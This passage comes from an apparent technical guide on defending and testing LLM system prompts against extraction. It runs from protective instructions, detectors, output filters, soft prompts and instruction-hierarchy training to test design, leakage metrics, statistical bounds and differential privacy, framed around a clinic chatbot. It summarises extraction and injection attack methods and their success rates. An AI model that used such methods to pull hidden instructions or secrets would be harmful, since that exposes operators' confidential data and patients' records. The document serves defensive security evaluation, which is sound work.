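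Careful rewording can help even without a search. In *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) took 46 system instructions that the models refused to reveal when asked directly, and had a reasoning model rewrite each one once before deployment. The new versions had explicit rules that also covered partial disclosure and overrode any user request. For one category of indirect request, leakage fell from 98% to 67% on GPT-4.1-mini, from 96% to 43% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 74% to 11% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. On Llama 3 8B it fell only from 96% to 76%, and for another category it did not fall at all.

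Before the rewriting, a tester who used only direct requests would have found no leakage from any of the 46. Sahu and colleagues don't report how the stricter wording affected honest answers, so an operator who copies the approach should check that separately.

### Attention drift

Yang and colleagues attribute the failure of protective instructions to the pattern in their attention measurements, in which successful extraction queries drew more attention than the instruction. They call this "attention drift" and measure the instruction's share of attention as

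A_def / (A_def + A_adv)

where A_def and A_adv are the average attention that the reply's tokens give to the tokens of the instruction and of the query.

The query's advantage starts small. The model gives each earlier token i a score ℓᵢ for how well it matches what the model is about to write, then turns the scores into attention weights:

aᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / ∑ⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

In successful attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, 3.6% of the query's tokens had a score of zero or more, compared with 3.3% of the instruction's tokens. Those scores averaged 0.73 for the query and 0.63 for the instruction. The exponential enlarges such differences, and Yang and colleagues found that it widened the gap sharply. The averages alone would give the query's tokens only about 19% more weight, so the sharp widening probably depends on a few tokens with much higher scores.

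The evidence is only correlational. A persuasive query might both attract attention and get the model to comply, and in that case moving the attention back might not prevent the leak.

### Query detection

An operator can put a query detector in front of any model to check each message and block those that look like extraction attempts. But a detector built for a different attack may do poorly. DataSentinel, which is designed to detect prompt injection, caught only 38.3% of the adversarial queries in LeakBench. Yang and colleagues explain that requests for the prompt often don't try to replace the assistant's task the way injections do.

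AdvGuard, the detector that Nayan and colleagues built, looks specifically for extraction. A classifier first scores each query by itself. AdvGuard then links the query to the most similar earlier one in the session, if the two are similar enough, and adds up the similarities w within each linked group C:

s_C = ∑ wᵢⱼ

Someone who keeps rephrasing a request builds up a group with a high total, while unrelated questions stay separate. A statistical test picks out groups with unusually high totals. An honest user who revises the same letter ten times can also produce such a group, so a small neural network then classifies the group as an attack or not based on its pattern of links.

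Nayan and colleagues tested the detector AdvGuard on four kinds of attack mixed with five collections of honest queries, with nine honest queries for each adversarial one. AdvGuard caught 91% to 100% of the adversarial queries and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the honest ones. It caught at least 94% of LeakAgent's queries, compared with about 71% for another detector, LLM Guard. On four small open models, AdvGuard reduced the exact-match rate of the PLeak and LeakAgent attacks from 73–95% to at most 1%. It added an average delay of 33 milliseconds.

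For the clinic, a false-alarm rate of 3.4% would mean 34 wrongly flagged messages for every 1,000 honest ones, probably far more than the number of real attacks. The rate was below 1% in most tests. A false alarm can still be a serious problem for the patient, because AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session once it judges a group to be an attack.

AdvGuard analyses past queries only once a group contains 30 of them. Until then it relies on the single-query classifier, which caught 69% of adversarial queries in one test and at least 95% in another with different attacks. A plain request often extracts a prompt at the first attempt, so one early miss may be enough to expose it. AdvGuard also tracks each session separately, and Nayan and colleagues do not intend it to stop attackers who cooperate across accounts.

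### Output filtering

An output filter checks the reply before the user sees it. The simplest kind blocks any reply that repeats a run of words from the system prompt. Jawad and Brunel tested one that looks for five consecutive words, and successful extraction from GPT-4.1-mini fell from 59% to 3%. When the model conveyed the prompt in different words, the same filter reduced successful extraction only to 48%. Hui and colleagues tested the PLeak attack against a sentence filter, and its exact-match rate fell to 30%.

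Word filters can also block correct answers. If the clinic's system prompt gives the opening hours, a filter could block the assistant from repeating them to a patient who asks when the clinic opens. The clinic could filter only the lines it wants to hide, such as the nurses' screening questions. But the assistant has to ask patients those questions, and a filter on their exact wording would interfere with that.

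Instead of matching words, PromptKeeper applies a statistical test to the probability the model assigns to each reply, to judge whether the reply looks like a leak. If it does, PromptKeeper generates another reply with a dummy system prompt in place of the real one. If the reply to a patient's honest question sets off the test, the patient gets an answer generated without the clinic's instructions.

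In LeakBench, PromptKeeper reduced leakage scores to 2.6 on Llama 2 and 2.5 on Mistral, but response quality was only 4.0 and 4.5. On Llama 3.1, it leaked more and gave lower-quality responses than some protective instructions. Yang and colleagues explain that PromptKeeper too often mistakes honest answers for leaks, because the probability of honest answers to open-ended questions varies so much.

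Nayan and colleagues got a much better result for PromptKeeper, with exact match of at most 1% for both PLeak and LeakAgent on all four of their models. Their models and queries differed from those in LeakBench. More importantly, their comparison measured only leakage, so a filter that replaced far too many honest answers could have scored just as well.

### Replacing the text with learned vectors

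A language model turns each token into a vector before processing it. A soft prompt is a sequence of such vectors learned through training, and they don't have to correspond to any words. PromptObfuscation replaces the system prompt with a soft prompt trained to make the model behave as it would with the original. SysVec instead inserts learned vectors into the model's intermediate layers. With either method, the context no longer contains the original wording for the model to copy, which explains leakage scores close to the minimum of 1.

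Quality falls because the vectors have to learn the prompt's effects from a limited set of example questions. On Llama 3.1, response quality was 5.3 with PromptObfuscation and 4.4 with SysVec, compared with 7.1 to 7.6 for the four published kinds of protective instruction. If the clinic's prompt says what to do when a patient mentions chest pain, but none of the training examples mentions it, the learned version might lose this rule. Nobody would notice until a patient needed it, which would be far worse for the clinic than a leaked prompt.

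Yang and colleagues saw a similar problem when they tested PromptObfuscation on three agents. It preserved the behaviour of an agent whose short prompt mainly set a persona. It did much worse on an agent with many complex rules, and was unreliable on one that had to search a document store.

Even with learned vectors, someone can still work out what the prompt does by reading ordinary answers, because the assistant has to follow the operator's rules.

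AREA, Yang and colleagues' own defence, keeps the original text. It adds a protective instruction and then a soft prompt, which training adjusts to minimize

λₜLₜ + λ_bL_b + λᵤLᵤ

The first term, Lₜ, falls when the start of the reply gives more attention to the protective instruction than to the user's query. L_b falls when the model becomes more likely to answer an extraction attempt with a fixed refusal. Lᵤ measures how much the answers to honest questions differ from those of the undefended assistant. The three λs set the balance between these terms. The model's own weights stay the same.

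AREA had leakage scores of 1.4 on Llama 3.1, 1.6 on Llama 2 and 2.1 on Mistral, with response quality of 7.1, 6.5 and 6.3. It also had the best balance of leakage and usefulness on larger models, up to 72 billion parameters. Preparing one system prompt on the three smaller models took about nine minutes on a data-centre GPU, compared with 12 to 39 minutes for the other two methods. The operator has to repeat this preparation whenever the prompt changes.

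These results don't prove that attention drift causes leaks, because L_b also trains the model to refuse. An operator may care more about how well AREA resists repeated attempts. Yang and colleagues had a language model revise its queries over 90 rounds. When the researchers chose the best queries by comparing the replies with the true prompt, semantic similarity reached about 0.67, mostly through paraphrases. A real attacker couldn't make that comparison, and the attacking model recovered less when it had only the replies, though leakage still rose slightly over time.

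Operators who rent a model normally can't use soft prompts, because commercial services accept text and not vectors. For the three agents, Yang and colleagues converted the soft prompts to ordinary text. AREA still reduced the agents' leakage and kept their behaviour close to that of the undefended versions.

### Training the model itself

The model's developer can also train it to give some instructions priority over others. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks system messages highest for the company's models, followed by developer, user and tool messages. If a developer tells a maths tutor not to give away answers, the tutor should offer a hint even when the student asks for the solution.

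Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the rule more exactly. Let B₀ contain every possible reply, and let Cᵢ contain the replies that the instructions at level i allow. Working down from the highest priority,

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if this leaves at least one reply; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

The model therefore ignores a lower instruction only when it conflicts with a higher one. If the clinic's system prompt includes no instruction to keep it confidential, a user's request to see it creates no conflict, and a model that follows the hierarchy perfectly could print the whole text. Operators still need to write that instruction, and the training makes the model more likely to obey it.

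Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning on tasks with a simple high-priority rule, such as keeping a PIN secret. An attacking model writes a message that conflicts with the rule, tries it on the model in training and revises it. A short program then checks whether the final reply obeys the rule. The tasks are easy apart from the conflict, so failures are unlikely to come from a lack of ability. Because a model could score well by refusing anything that mentions a password, in some tasks the model is told that the password isn't confidential, and a refusal counts as a failure.

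The trained version, GPT-5-Mini-R, obeyed the higher-priority instruction in an average of 94.1% of cases across 16 tests, up from 84.1%. One of these tests measures extraction directly by having users try to get the answer to a maths problem out of a tutor's hidden instructions. Resistance rose from 96% to 99% when the answer was in the system message and from 97% to 99% when it was in the developer message.

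Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models, with bounties for success. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of their assigned tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they averaged more attempts per task against the trained model (52, compared with 33). The tasks were of the same types as those used in training, so the gain might be smaller on a long commercial prompt.

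After the training, scores on science and mathematics tests hardly changed, but the model's win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model in chat comparisons fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40. When Guo and colleagues left out the tasks that penalize needless refusals, helpfulness on safety-related questions dropped from 0.77 to 0.61.

### What system cards report

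A system card is a developer's description of a model and its safety tests. An operator who rents a model can't retrain it but can compare system cards before choosing. The most useful figure for that comparison would be an extraction score.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes such a test, in which a malicious user message is meant to extract a secret from the system prompt. It says that gpt-5-main, the faster model for everyday questions, had got worse on the instruction hierarchy tests, which include this one, and that OpenAI will fix this. It reports prompt injection results separately.

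The robustness section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) covers jailbreaks and prompt injection but has no extraction score. Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, resisted all the known injections that arrived through connectors, which link the model to outside services such as email, and 91% of a stronger set aimed at search and function calls. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update for the versions in ChatGPT, also reports a perfect score for connectors but has no extraction score.

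TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI added further results to the main GPT-5.6 card on 3 August. Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks by GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find such failures. For indirect attacks, where the instructions are hidden in material that an agent reads, the average failure rate was 3.77% for Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% for the smaller Terra and Luna. The Decoder also reports that about 3.8% of "stronger" injections still succeed. OpenAI used GPT-Red in training its production models, including GPT-5.6, so an unfamiliar attacker might succeed more often.

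Sol's failure rate was thus zero, 0.05%, 3.77% or 9%, depending on the injection test. None of these is the chance that it will reveal its system prompt. An injection test measures whether an attacker can make the model follow the wrong instruction, not whether the model reveals hidden text, which is what an extraction test measures. Attackers can use injection to extract a prompt, but a model can also disclose its prompt in reply to a polite question that overrides nothing. A supplier's injection score therefore doesn't show how well a model keeps its prompt secret.

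### Combining defences

Adding a second defence doesn't always help. Guo and colleagues tried several additions, such as repeating the high-priority instruction after the user's message or having a second model rewrite the reply. These made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust and only slightly less capable. On the trained model, they added little robustness and reduced capability more, and some reduced robustness as well.

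Extra protection was more useful against persistent attackers. A second model that checked each reply reduced the paid attackers' success rate from 11.7% to 7.1%. It also slowed the progress of an attacking model that Guo and colleagues trained against GPT-5-Mini-R.

Multiplying the failure rates of two defences gives their combined failure rate only if the failures are independent. If a detector misses 5% of attacks and the model leaks in response to 5%, then 0.25% would get through both under independence. The combined rate may be higher, because a query that seems harmless enough to pass the detector may also be one the model will answer.

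The clinic rents its model, so it can use protective instructions, a query detector and an output filter, but it can't use SysVec or train the model itself to follow an instruction hierarchy. It needs none of these defences for the opening hours and emergency advice. An optimized suffix is a sensible first step for the screening questions, since it has little effect on honest users and the clinic can check how it changes their answers. A detector is worth adding only if the clinic can tolerate the false alarms. Patients' notes and the booking key need access controls outside the model, because even the best of these defences sometimes fails.

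## Testing a deployment and reading the result

Published leakage rates were measured on other people's prompts, models and filters, so the clinic has to test its own assistant once it has chosen its defences. Unlike an outside researcher, the clinic knows the hidden text and can compare it with whatever the assistant reveals.

### A copy with known secrets

*AI security testing*, a public guide from the OWASP AI Exchange, starts with defining the objectives and scope. The clinic has to decide which items in its table of hidden text to test, and against which kinds of attackers. It also needs permission from its model provider and any other company whose servers the test will use, because hundreds of extraction attempts look like an attack.

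The test should run on a copy of the application that no patient uses. The copy needs the same model version, settings, tools and filters as the live assistant, and a document store of similar size, because a search over ten documents behaves differently from one over ten thousand. The clinic replaces the real secrets with records of invented patients and a booking key that grants no access, so a successful attempt harms nobody.

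The clinic then adds markers, which are harmless strings or statements that appear nowhere else. It puts a different marker in the system prompt, the fee policy and each invented patient's notes, so it can tell where a leaked passage came from. *ContextLeak* (Choi, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a method for auditing systems that put private examples in a model's context, tried random hexadecimal characters, rare words and plainly false statements. A string of 16 random hexadecimal characters has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, so a model won't produce the right one by luck. A false statement is weaker proof of a leak, but a tester can still recognize it after the model has reworded it.

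A reply can leak the system prompt without its marker, so a missing marker is much weaker evidence than one that appears. Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, tested two open-source tools, Vigil and Rebuff, that put a random marker in front of the system prompt and raise an alarm if it appears in a reply. They used 11,000 queries that had reliably extracted their test application's prompt. Depending on the type of query, the default marker checks caught 0% to 1% of them, presumably because the model repeated the instructions without the marker. When the researchers added a line explaining the marker to the model, Rebuff's check caught 41% to 94%, but that line also changes the prompt being tested. It is safer to leave the prompt unchanged and compare each reply with the whole hidden text as well as searching it for the marker.

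Choi and colleagues insert the marker in a random half of the runs, and an auditor who doesn't know which half judges from each output whether the marker was present. The runs without a marker measure false alarms, which can occur when a model repeats a marker that the query mentioned. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% means the output always revealed whether the marker was present. With 100 runs, guessing will usually score between 40% and 60%, so a result of 57% would not be evidence of a leak.

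The same design can test a supplier's claim of differential privacy. Let TPR be the share of runs with a marker in which the auditor correctly reports it, and FPR the share of runs without one in which the auditor wrongly does. Leaving aside sampling error, epsilon must then be at least

max{ log(TPR / FPR), log((1 − FPR) / (1 − TPR)) }

With rates of 90% and 10%, this is log 9, or about 2.2, which would contradict a claimed epsilon of 1.

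### Running the test

Published benchmarks let the clinic compare its results with other people's. But some, such as LeakBench, take their system prompts from public collections, which the model may have seen in training. The clinic learns more by running a benchmark's queries against its own prompt.

A test should record every attempt, including the full text sent to the model, the raw reply, the reply after filtering, any tool calls and the time. The raw reply shows whether the model refused or a filter caught the leak. Requests that time out need their own category, because counting them as failed attacks understates the leakage rate. These logs contain the hidden text, so they need the same protection.

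The clinic should also ask the copy ordinary questions, as LeakBench does, and ask a version without the defences the same questions. Comparing the answers measures how many patients the defences would turn away. Ordinary questions can also reveal leaks that need no attack. If the tester logs in as one invented patient and asks about an appointment, another patient's marker should never appear in the reply or in the text the application sent to the model.

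### What the metrics miss

To score a reply, the tester has to choose a measure of how much it revealed. *PTP* and Das and colleagues define most of the common measures.

| Metric | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Recovered text identical to the hidden text | A full copy with one changed character or an added greeting |
| Substring match | The whole hidden text, unchanged, somewhere in the reply | Paraphrases and partial leaks |
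| BLEU | Short runs of words that both texts share | Paraphrases, and changes of meaning that need few words |
| ROUGE-L | The longest series of words that both texts have in the same order | The same |
| Semantic similarity | Closeness of the two texts' embeddings | Wrong names and numbers, and whether the reply is only on the same subject |
| Model as judge | Another model's verdict | Whatever its instructions leave out |

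In the calendar example from Li and colleagues, the version that told the agent to refuse every task scored 84.0 on ROUGE-L, compared with 27.3 for a structured paraphrase that kept the content. The higher score is easy to reproduce. If "user's" counts as two words, the original has 22 words and the refusing version 28, and they share 21 in the same order:

ROUGE-L = 2 × 21 / (22 + 28) = 0.84

The refusing version omits only one word of the original, "should". Its added refusals reverse the meaning, but they lower the score only by making the text longer. Some researchers count only the share of the original that reappears, which here is 21/22, or 95%. The refusing version would count as a leak under the 90% threshold used by Zhang and colleagues and by Jawad and Brunel.

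Li and colleagues chose this example to make a point, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs. But *Reverse Engineering User Stories from Code using Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar weakness with 60 pairs of short software descriptions. Pairs with the same meaning that differed in about half their words averaged 65 on BLEU and 55 on ROUGE, while pairs with different meanings averaged 56 and 50. These scores are too close for either measure to separate the two groups reliably.

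Semantic similarity can also mislead. In another of Li and colleagues' tests, one attack on a stock-control assistant got only an empty stock report with a note that information was missing, yet this scored 83 out of 100 for similarity to the system prompt. Their own method, ExtraHerO, recovered the assistant's tools and its rule for reordering stock but scored only 85. The share of key terms recovered separated the two much better, at 43% and 100%. However, this measure doesn't penalize inventions, and ExtraHerO's text also listed duties that the real prompt never mentioned, such as regulatory compliance.

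A judge model's score depends on its instructions. Jawad and Brunel told theirs to give a zero unless the reply fully preserved the prompt's meaning. Under that rule, a reply that disclosed only the clinic's booking key would count as no leak, so the clinic should score each secret separately.

### Testing what the recovered text can do

Li and colleagues add two measures that don't depend on wording. The first, functionality, is whether the recovered prompt reproduces the application's behaviour. The tester gives the recovered prompt to the same model the application uses, asks this copy and the original the same new questions, and compares the answers.

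For agents, Li and colleagues also compared actions, such as which button the agent pressed. Copies made by earlier attacks often wrote text similar to the original agent's, but most completely failed to reproduce its final actions. Li and colleagues attribute the similar text to the underlying model, which understands the task without the hidden prompt. A tester can control for this by adding a third version with a generic one-line prompt. If that version matches the original as well as the copy does, the recovered details made no measurable difference.

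The other measure, adversarial utility, is how much the recovered prompt helps a later attack:

utility = success rate with the recovered prompt − success rate without it

The difference was about 63 percentage points for ExtraHerO on chatbots, but the wording of the later attack also differed between the two conditions. A fairer comparison would keep the wording the same and replace the recovered prompt with an invented one for the same job. The clinic can run this test with a harmless goal, such as making the assistant print an agreed phrase. A large difference would be a reason to fix whatever the later attack exploits, even if the clinic doesn't mind publishing the prompt.

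### Prompts that the model invented

A model asked for its instructions may make some up. A clinic testing its own deployment can detect this by comparing the answer with its prompt file, but an outsider needs another way to confirm it. When Yang and colleagues could not reach a developer, they relied on consistent answers and two reviewers.

Consistency is imperfect evidence that a model's answer is correct. Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, found that techniques for detecting made-up answers measure a model's consistency rather than its correctness.

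Independent evidence is better where it exists. Zheng and colleagues compared the prompt they extracted from one of Claude Code's helpers with a copy others had recovered from the program's published software package. The semantic similarity was 0.94, and the two texts gave the same instructions in different words. This is good evidence for that extraction, but it doesn't confirm the prompts they reported for 41 other models.

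Even a published prompt may not show whether an extraction is accurate. In March 2024, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly extracted the same text from Claude 3 Sonnet. It lacked three sentences from the version Anthropic had published and contained one extra sentence. They thought Anthropic had probably changed the prompt in the nine days between the two versions. Anthropic could have checked this quickly, but an outsider could not rule out an error by the model.

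If the clinic puts a new random string, or marker, in each version of its live prompt, a stranger who produces the string has the real text, and the clinic knows which version leaked. A customer who wants to check a supplier's claim can ask the supplier to put a string the customer chooses in a test copy, then try to extract it.

### No leaks in 300 attempts

Suppose the clinic makes 300 attempts and finds no leak. If each attempt independently has a chance p of success, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives

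p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If every extraction attempt in a test fails, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is approximately three divided by the number of attempts. If the true rate were above the limit, a test of that length would have no successes less than one time in twenty.

A rate of 1% sounds low, but an attacker can try more than once. The chance of at least one success in N independent attempts is

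1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The clinic's clean result is therefore compatible with a system that would probably leak to someone who spent an afternoon on it. At 0.05% per attempt, about the rate OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol under direct injection attacks, 1,000 attempts have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. The clinic would need about 6,000 attempts without a leak to support a claim of 0.05%.

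### Why real attempts are not independent

The clinic might have made its 300 attempts by sending 30 queries ten times each. If the model nearly always gives the same answer to the same query, the test is worth closer to 30 attempts than 300, and the upper limit is then nearly 10%.

Success rates also vary between targets. The same average can come from a few system prompts that leak almost every time or from many that leak occasionally, and extra attempts extract far more prompts in the second case.

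Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, built this variation into a forecast for jailbreaks. If Sₙ is the share of targets on which at least one of n attempts succeeds, then for a larger number of attempts N

1 − S_N ≈ (1 − Sₙ)(n / N)^α

The tester estimates α from the results. A small α means that many targets almost never fail, so extra attempts add little. If 34% of targets fail within 100 attempts and α is 0.1, the formula predicts that 48% will fail within 1,000. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, forecasts from 100 attempts to 1,000 were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12.0 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth. This is a reason to report how many secrets leaked after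 one, ten and 100 attempts. If no attempt succeeds, the tester can't estimate α or use the formula.

The forecast also assumes that the attacker learns nothing between attempts. Real attackers read each reply and change the next query, as the automated attacks did when Nayan and colleagues tested their detector. Once a query works, the attacker can reuse it or post it online, and the chance of success on the next attempt may be close to 100%.

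The 1% limit applies only to queries like the 300 that the clinic tried, and an attacker can write other kinds. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tailored attacks to 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their success rate was above 90% against most of them, although rates near zero had been reported for most of the 12 in tests that used fixed sets of attacks or weak searches.

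The clinic should therefore also hire testers who know how its defences work and can revise their queries after each reply. One tester's attempts depend on each other, so it makes more sense to count testers than queries. If ten testers each spend a day on the copy and none succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the chance that another tester of similar skill would succeed in a day is 26%. This is much higher than 1%, but it is more relevant because it applies to people who know the defences and adapt their queries.

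### What the report should state

A reader can't interpret a leakage rate without knowing how the tester obtained it. The clinic's report might contain these entries.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Date | 1 to 5 December 2026 |
| Version | The provider's exact name for the model, and the versions of the system prompt, filters and search settings |
| Access | The chat window, logged in as an invented patient; the ten hired testers also had a description of the filters |
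| Number of attempts | 300 different published queries, each sent once; ten testers for one day each, with their queries counted separately; 12 requests that timed out |
| Metrics | Markers found, share of the hidden text repeated, and a judge's verdict for each secret, with the thresholds and the false-alarm rate |
| Ordinary use | 500 patients' questions, with the number refused or answered wrongly |

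The number of attempts matters even when the test finds no leaks. After 20 independent attempts without a leak, a supplier could claim only that the chance of a leak is below about 14% per attempt. The version and date matter because a provider can update a model without changing its name. The clinic should ask for a fixed version if the provider offers one, and repeat the test whenever the model, the prompt, a filter or the search changes.

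## What confidentiality guarantee can be given

A test without leaks supports a claim only about attacks like those in the test. The clinic can sometimes make a stronger promise based on how it built the application. The table lists the promises from weakest to strongest.

| Promise | Evidence that supports it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model has an instruction not to reveal the text | The wording of the system prompt | Nearly everything: many applications with such an instruction leaked anyway |
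| The assistant resisted stated tests | A dated report with the number and kind of attempts | Other attacks, more attempts and later versions |
| The replies can carry only a limited amount of information | A fixed list of replies that code enforces, and a cap on queries | Short secrets, and leaks through timing |
| The model never receives the text when this user asks | The code and settings that decide what enters the context, checked with invented accounts | Bugs, stolen files, and people who may read the text anyway |

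OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* warns that training a model not to reveal its prompt does not guarantee that it never will. Any guarantee must also specify who should not see the text, because a patient's own notes can safely be in the context when that patient is the one asking.

### Using a secret reveals something about it

Let S be the hidden text and Y the reply to a query. The mutual information I(S; Y) is zero only if every reply has the same probability whatever S contains. In that case the operator could delete S and no user would notice. A prompt that affects the replies therefore reveals something about itself, so the operator can't keep it completely secret. How much it reveals can vary. A rule that affects one answer in a thousand may reveal very little, and users may be unable to work out its wording.

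Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, tested eight commercial models that were told to protect a random number while answering harmless, unrelated requests. The models had no reason to use the number in these answers, and they refused all 160 direct requests for it. The researchers then trained small decoders to guess the number from the text of the ordinary answers, with only black-box access to the models.

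The decoders recovered every two-digit number in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four digits, they recovered 82% of the numbers from Claude Opus and 44% from Gemini Pro. With eight digits, the best result was 41% of the individual digits, compared with 10% for guessing. On GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, the decoders never did better than chance with four or more digits.

Fairoze and colleagues suggest that a model reveals the secret number by avoiding it. When they replaced a short confidentiality instruction with a long, detailed one, the share of digits recovered from Claude Opus rose from 5% to 64%. Telling a model to protect a particular value can therefore make that value easier to infer.

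These are the best results over many combinations of requests and decoders. The attacker also had to know the number's length, and the decoder could recover nothing when the model was given a general instruction to be discreet. The researchers conclude that more capable models leak more, but they tested only eight models, and one of those that leaked, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, is a lightweight model.

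The same team tried to infer 15 facts about users, such as health conditions, from routine text that Claude Opus wrote for them. Their classifier detected 64% of the true facts but also wrongly reported about 32% of the false ones, so a positive result is far from conclusive. But a judge model that searched the wording for the facts detected only 8%, so a test that relies on such a judge can miss this kind of leak.

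### A limit on what replies can carry

Suppose the clinic replaces the chatbot's free text with four fixed replies: "booked", "no appointment free", "call reception" and "call an ambulance". Each reply is one of four possibilities, so it carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. After n queries there are 4ⁿ possible series of replies, while a random 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values. To identify every key with certainty, an attacker needs

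4ⁿ ≥ 2¹²⁸, so n ≥ 64

Optimizing the queries can't get around this bound, because it depends only on the number of possible replies. An attacker who makes fewer queries can still guess the key, with a probability of at most 4ⁿ / 2¹²⁸ after n queries, which is one in four after 63 and about one in 268 million after 50. In a sensible design the replies wouldn't depend on the key, so no number of queries would reveal it.

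The clinic has to count everything a user can observe. An error message is a fifth possible reply, and a response time that varies with the key reveals more information. The clinic also has to add up the queries from all accounts, since attackers can pool their results. The limit is only useful for long random secrets. A random four-digit PIN has about 13.3 bits, so seven queries could be enough to find it, and a single query can reveal whether a named person is a patient.

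Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, give a more general version. If the secret has K equally likely values, each query reveals at most I bits about it, and the attacker accepts a probability β of being wrong, the number of queries N must satisfy

N ≥ ((1 − β) log₂ K − 1) / I

With K = 2¹²⁸, I = 2 and β close to zero, this gives 63.5, which again rounds up to 64 queries. Their shorter formula, log₂(1/β) / I, can overstate the number of queries an attacker needs when the secret is short. For example, a single reply can reveal a yes-or-no fact without error, but the formula gives about seven queries for an error rate of 1%.

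Kaneko and Baldwin also ran system-prompt extraction and two other kinds of attack on seven models. The attacks needed about a thousand queries when they could use only the answers, about a hundred with token probabilities as well, and a few dozen when the model's full reasoning was visible. Hiding the reasoning and probabilities therefore slows an attacker down. But they estimated the bits revealed per query from the attacks they tried, and a better query may reveal more.

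The limit is too high to be useful for free text. A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry almost 15 bits, so nine tokens can encode a 128-bit key. Any reply that answers a patient's question could therefore contain the whole key.

### Differential privacy

Some collections are useful mainly for what their records have in common, such as how patients usually describe a migraine. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect an output. A randomized procedure M has this property if, for any two collections D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set A of possible outputs,

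Pr[M(D) ∈ A] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ A] + δ

Here δ is a small allowance for failure. With δ = 0 and ε = 1, adding or removing a record changes the probability of an output by a factor of at most 2.72. If a reply has a probability of 1% without one patient's record, its probability with the record is at most 2.72%.

The epsilons of successive answers add up, a rule known as basic composition. Ten answers at ε = 1 have a combined ε of 10, which allows a factor of about 22,000. Zhang (2026) calculates in *From One Query to Many* that when someone tests whether a record is in the collection, the gap between the rates of correct and false detections can be at most 0.46 at ε = 1 but can reach 0.9999 at ε = 10. Real attacks on two protected retrieval systems at ε = 10 did about as well as guessing on the data tested, although the guarantee would have permitted almost complete success.

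Differential privacy can protect examples that an operator places in the context to show the model how to do a task. *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) describes earlier methods that add noise while combining the model's predictions from different examples, or let separate groups of examples vote on the answer. When a method protects each token separately, longer answers use up more of the privacy budget. Earlier private methods evidently lost far more accuracy than privacy required, since *Private PoEtry* (Romijnders, Derakhshani and colleagues, 2026) improved on their accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on average.

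Private retrieval has a similar problem. DPSparseVoteRAG, which has groups of retrieved documents vote on each token, usually needs an ε of at least 10 per answer to outperform a model without any documents. A later method, DP-KSA, does so from an ε of about 2. *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection* (2026) tested the older GPT-2 model on the Enron emails and measured perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better. Perplexity was 3.31 without retrieval and 2.87 with unprotected retrieval. With DPSparseVoteRAG, it was 42.17 at ε = 1, 4.22 at ε = 5 and 2.96 at ε = 10. At the two stricter settings, switching retrieval off would have given better predictions and protected the documents completely.

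These budgets each cover one answer. A hundred answers at ε = 10 have a combined ε of 1,000 under basic composition, and Zhang shows that tighter general formulas hardly reduce it. *Private-RAG* (2025) instead gives each document its own budget and stops using the document once the budget is used up. In its main experiments, the budget covered one use. If questions arrive independently and 1% of them need a certain document, there is an even chance that it will be unavailable after about 70 questions. If a quarter of them need it, that takes fewer than three, so a commonly needed document such as the clinic's leaflet on fasting before blood tests might become unavailable within a morning.

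Another approach is to generate an artificial document collection once, with differential privacy, and search only that collection. Users can then ask any number of questions without further privacy loss, but the collection will lack many details of the original documents.

These guarantees are even weaker in a clinic. If a patient has 20 records, an ε of 10 per document guarantees only an ε of 200 for the patient. And if the assistant displays its source documents, the guarantee holds only if it shows any particular document with a probability of at most δ, because it couldn't show that document if it weren't in the collection.

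For fine-tuning, developers limit how much each example can change the weights in a training step and add noise to the combined change. The guarantee covers the finished weights and therefore every later answer, however many questions people ask. This method lowers accuracy, usually most for small organizations, because noise large enough to hide one chat among several thousand also hides much of what the chats have in common. The clinic would have to treat all of a patient's chats as one record for the guarantee to cover the patient and not just each single chat.

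A system prompt is the only record of its kind and should affect every answer. Suppose the clinic's prompt gives the closing time as six, and the assistant answers "six" 99% of the time when patients ask. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, it would have to answer "six" at least 36% of the time even if the prompt gave five. An assistant that told over a third of patients the wrong closing time would be useless, and asking it a few times would still reveal which prompt it had. The same applies when patients ask about their own notes, since the answer should depend heavily on that one record.

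Zhang argues that an ε quoted for a retrieval system means little unless the supplier also states what counts as one record, and how many answers and which outputs the ε covers. NIST finalized guidelines in March 2025 for evaluating differential privacy claims, such as a claim that nobody could re-identify a person in a database.

### Guarantees from the surrounding system

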